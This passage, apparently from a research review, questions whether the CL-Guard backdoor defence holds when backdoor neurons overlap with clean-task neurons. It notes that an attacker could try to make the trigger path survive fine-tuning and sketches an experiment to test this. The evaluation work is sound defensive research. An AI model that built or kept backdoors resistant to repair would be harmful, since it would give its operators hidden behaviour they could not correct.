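CL-Guard might still work even if backdoor neurons enter the critical set, because its training stages may break the path from the trigger to the target class. But an attacker who controls training could also try to make that path resistant to fine-tuning, and tests against the standard attacks provide no evidence on whether this would work.

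The claim could be tested on a model in which the clean task and the backdoor share neurons, after confirming that the backdoor works before the repair. The test would count how many of the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change enter the critical set, and measure accuracy and ASR after each of CL-Guard's three stages. It would also need a final measurement after brief retraining, because other repaired models have relearned their backdoors within a few epochs. If many backdoor neurons entered the set but the ASR stayed low, the protection would have to come from the training stages instead of the selection.
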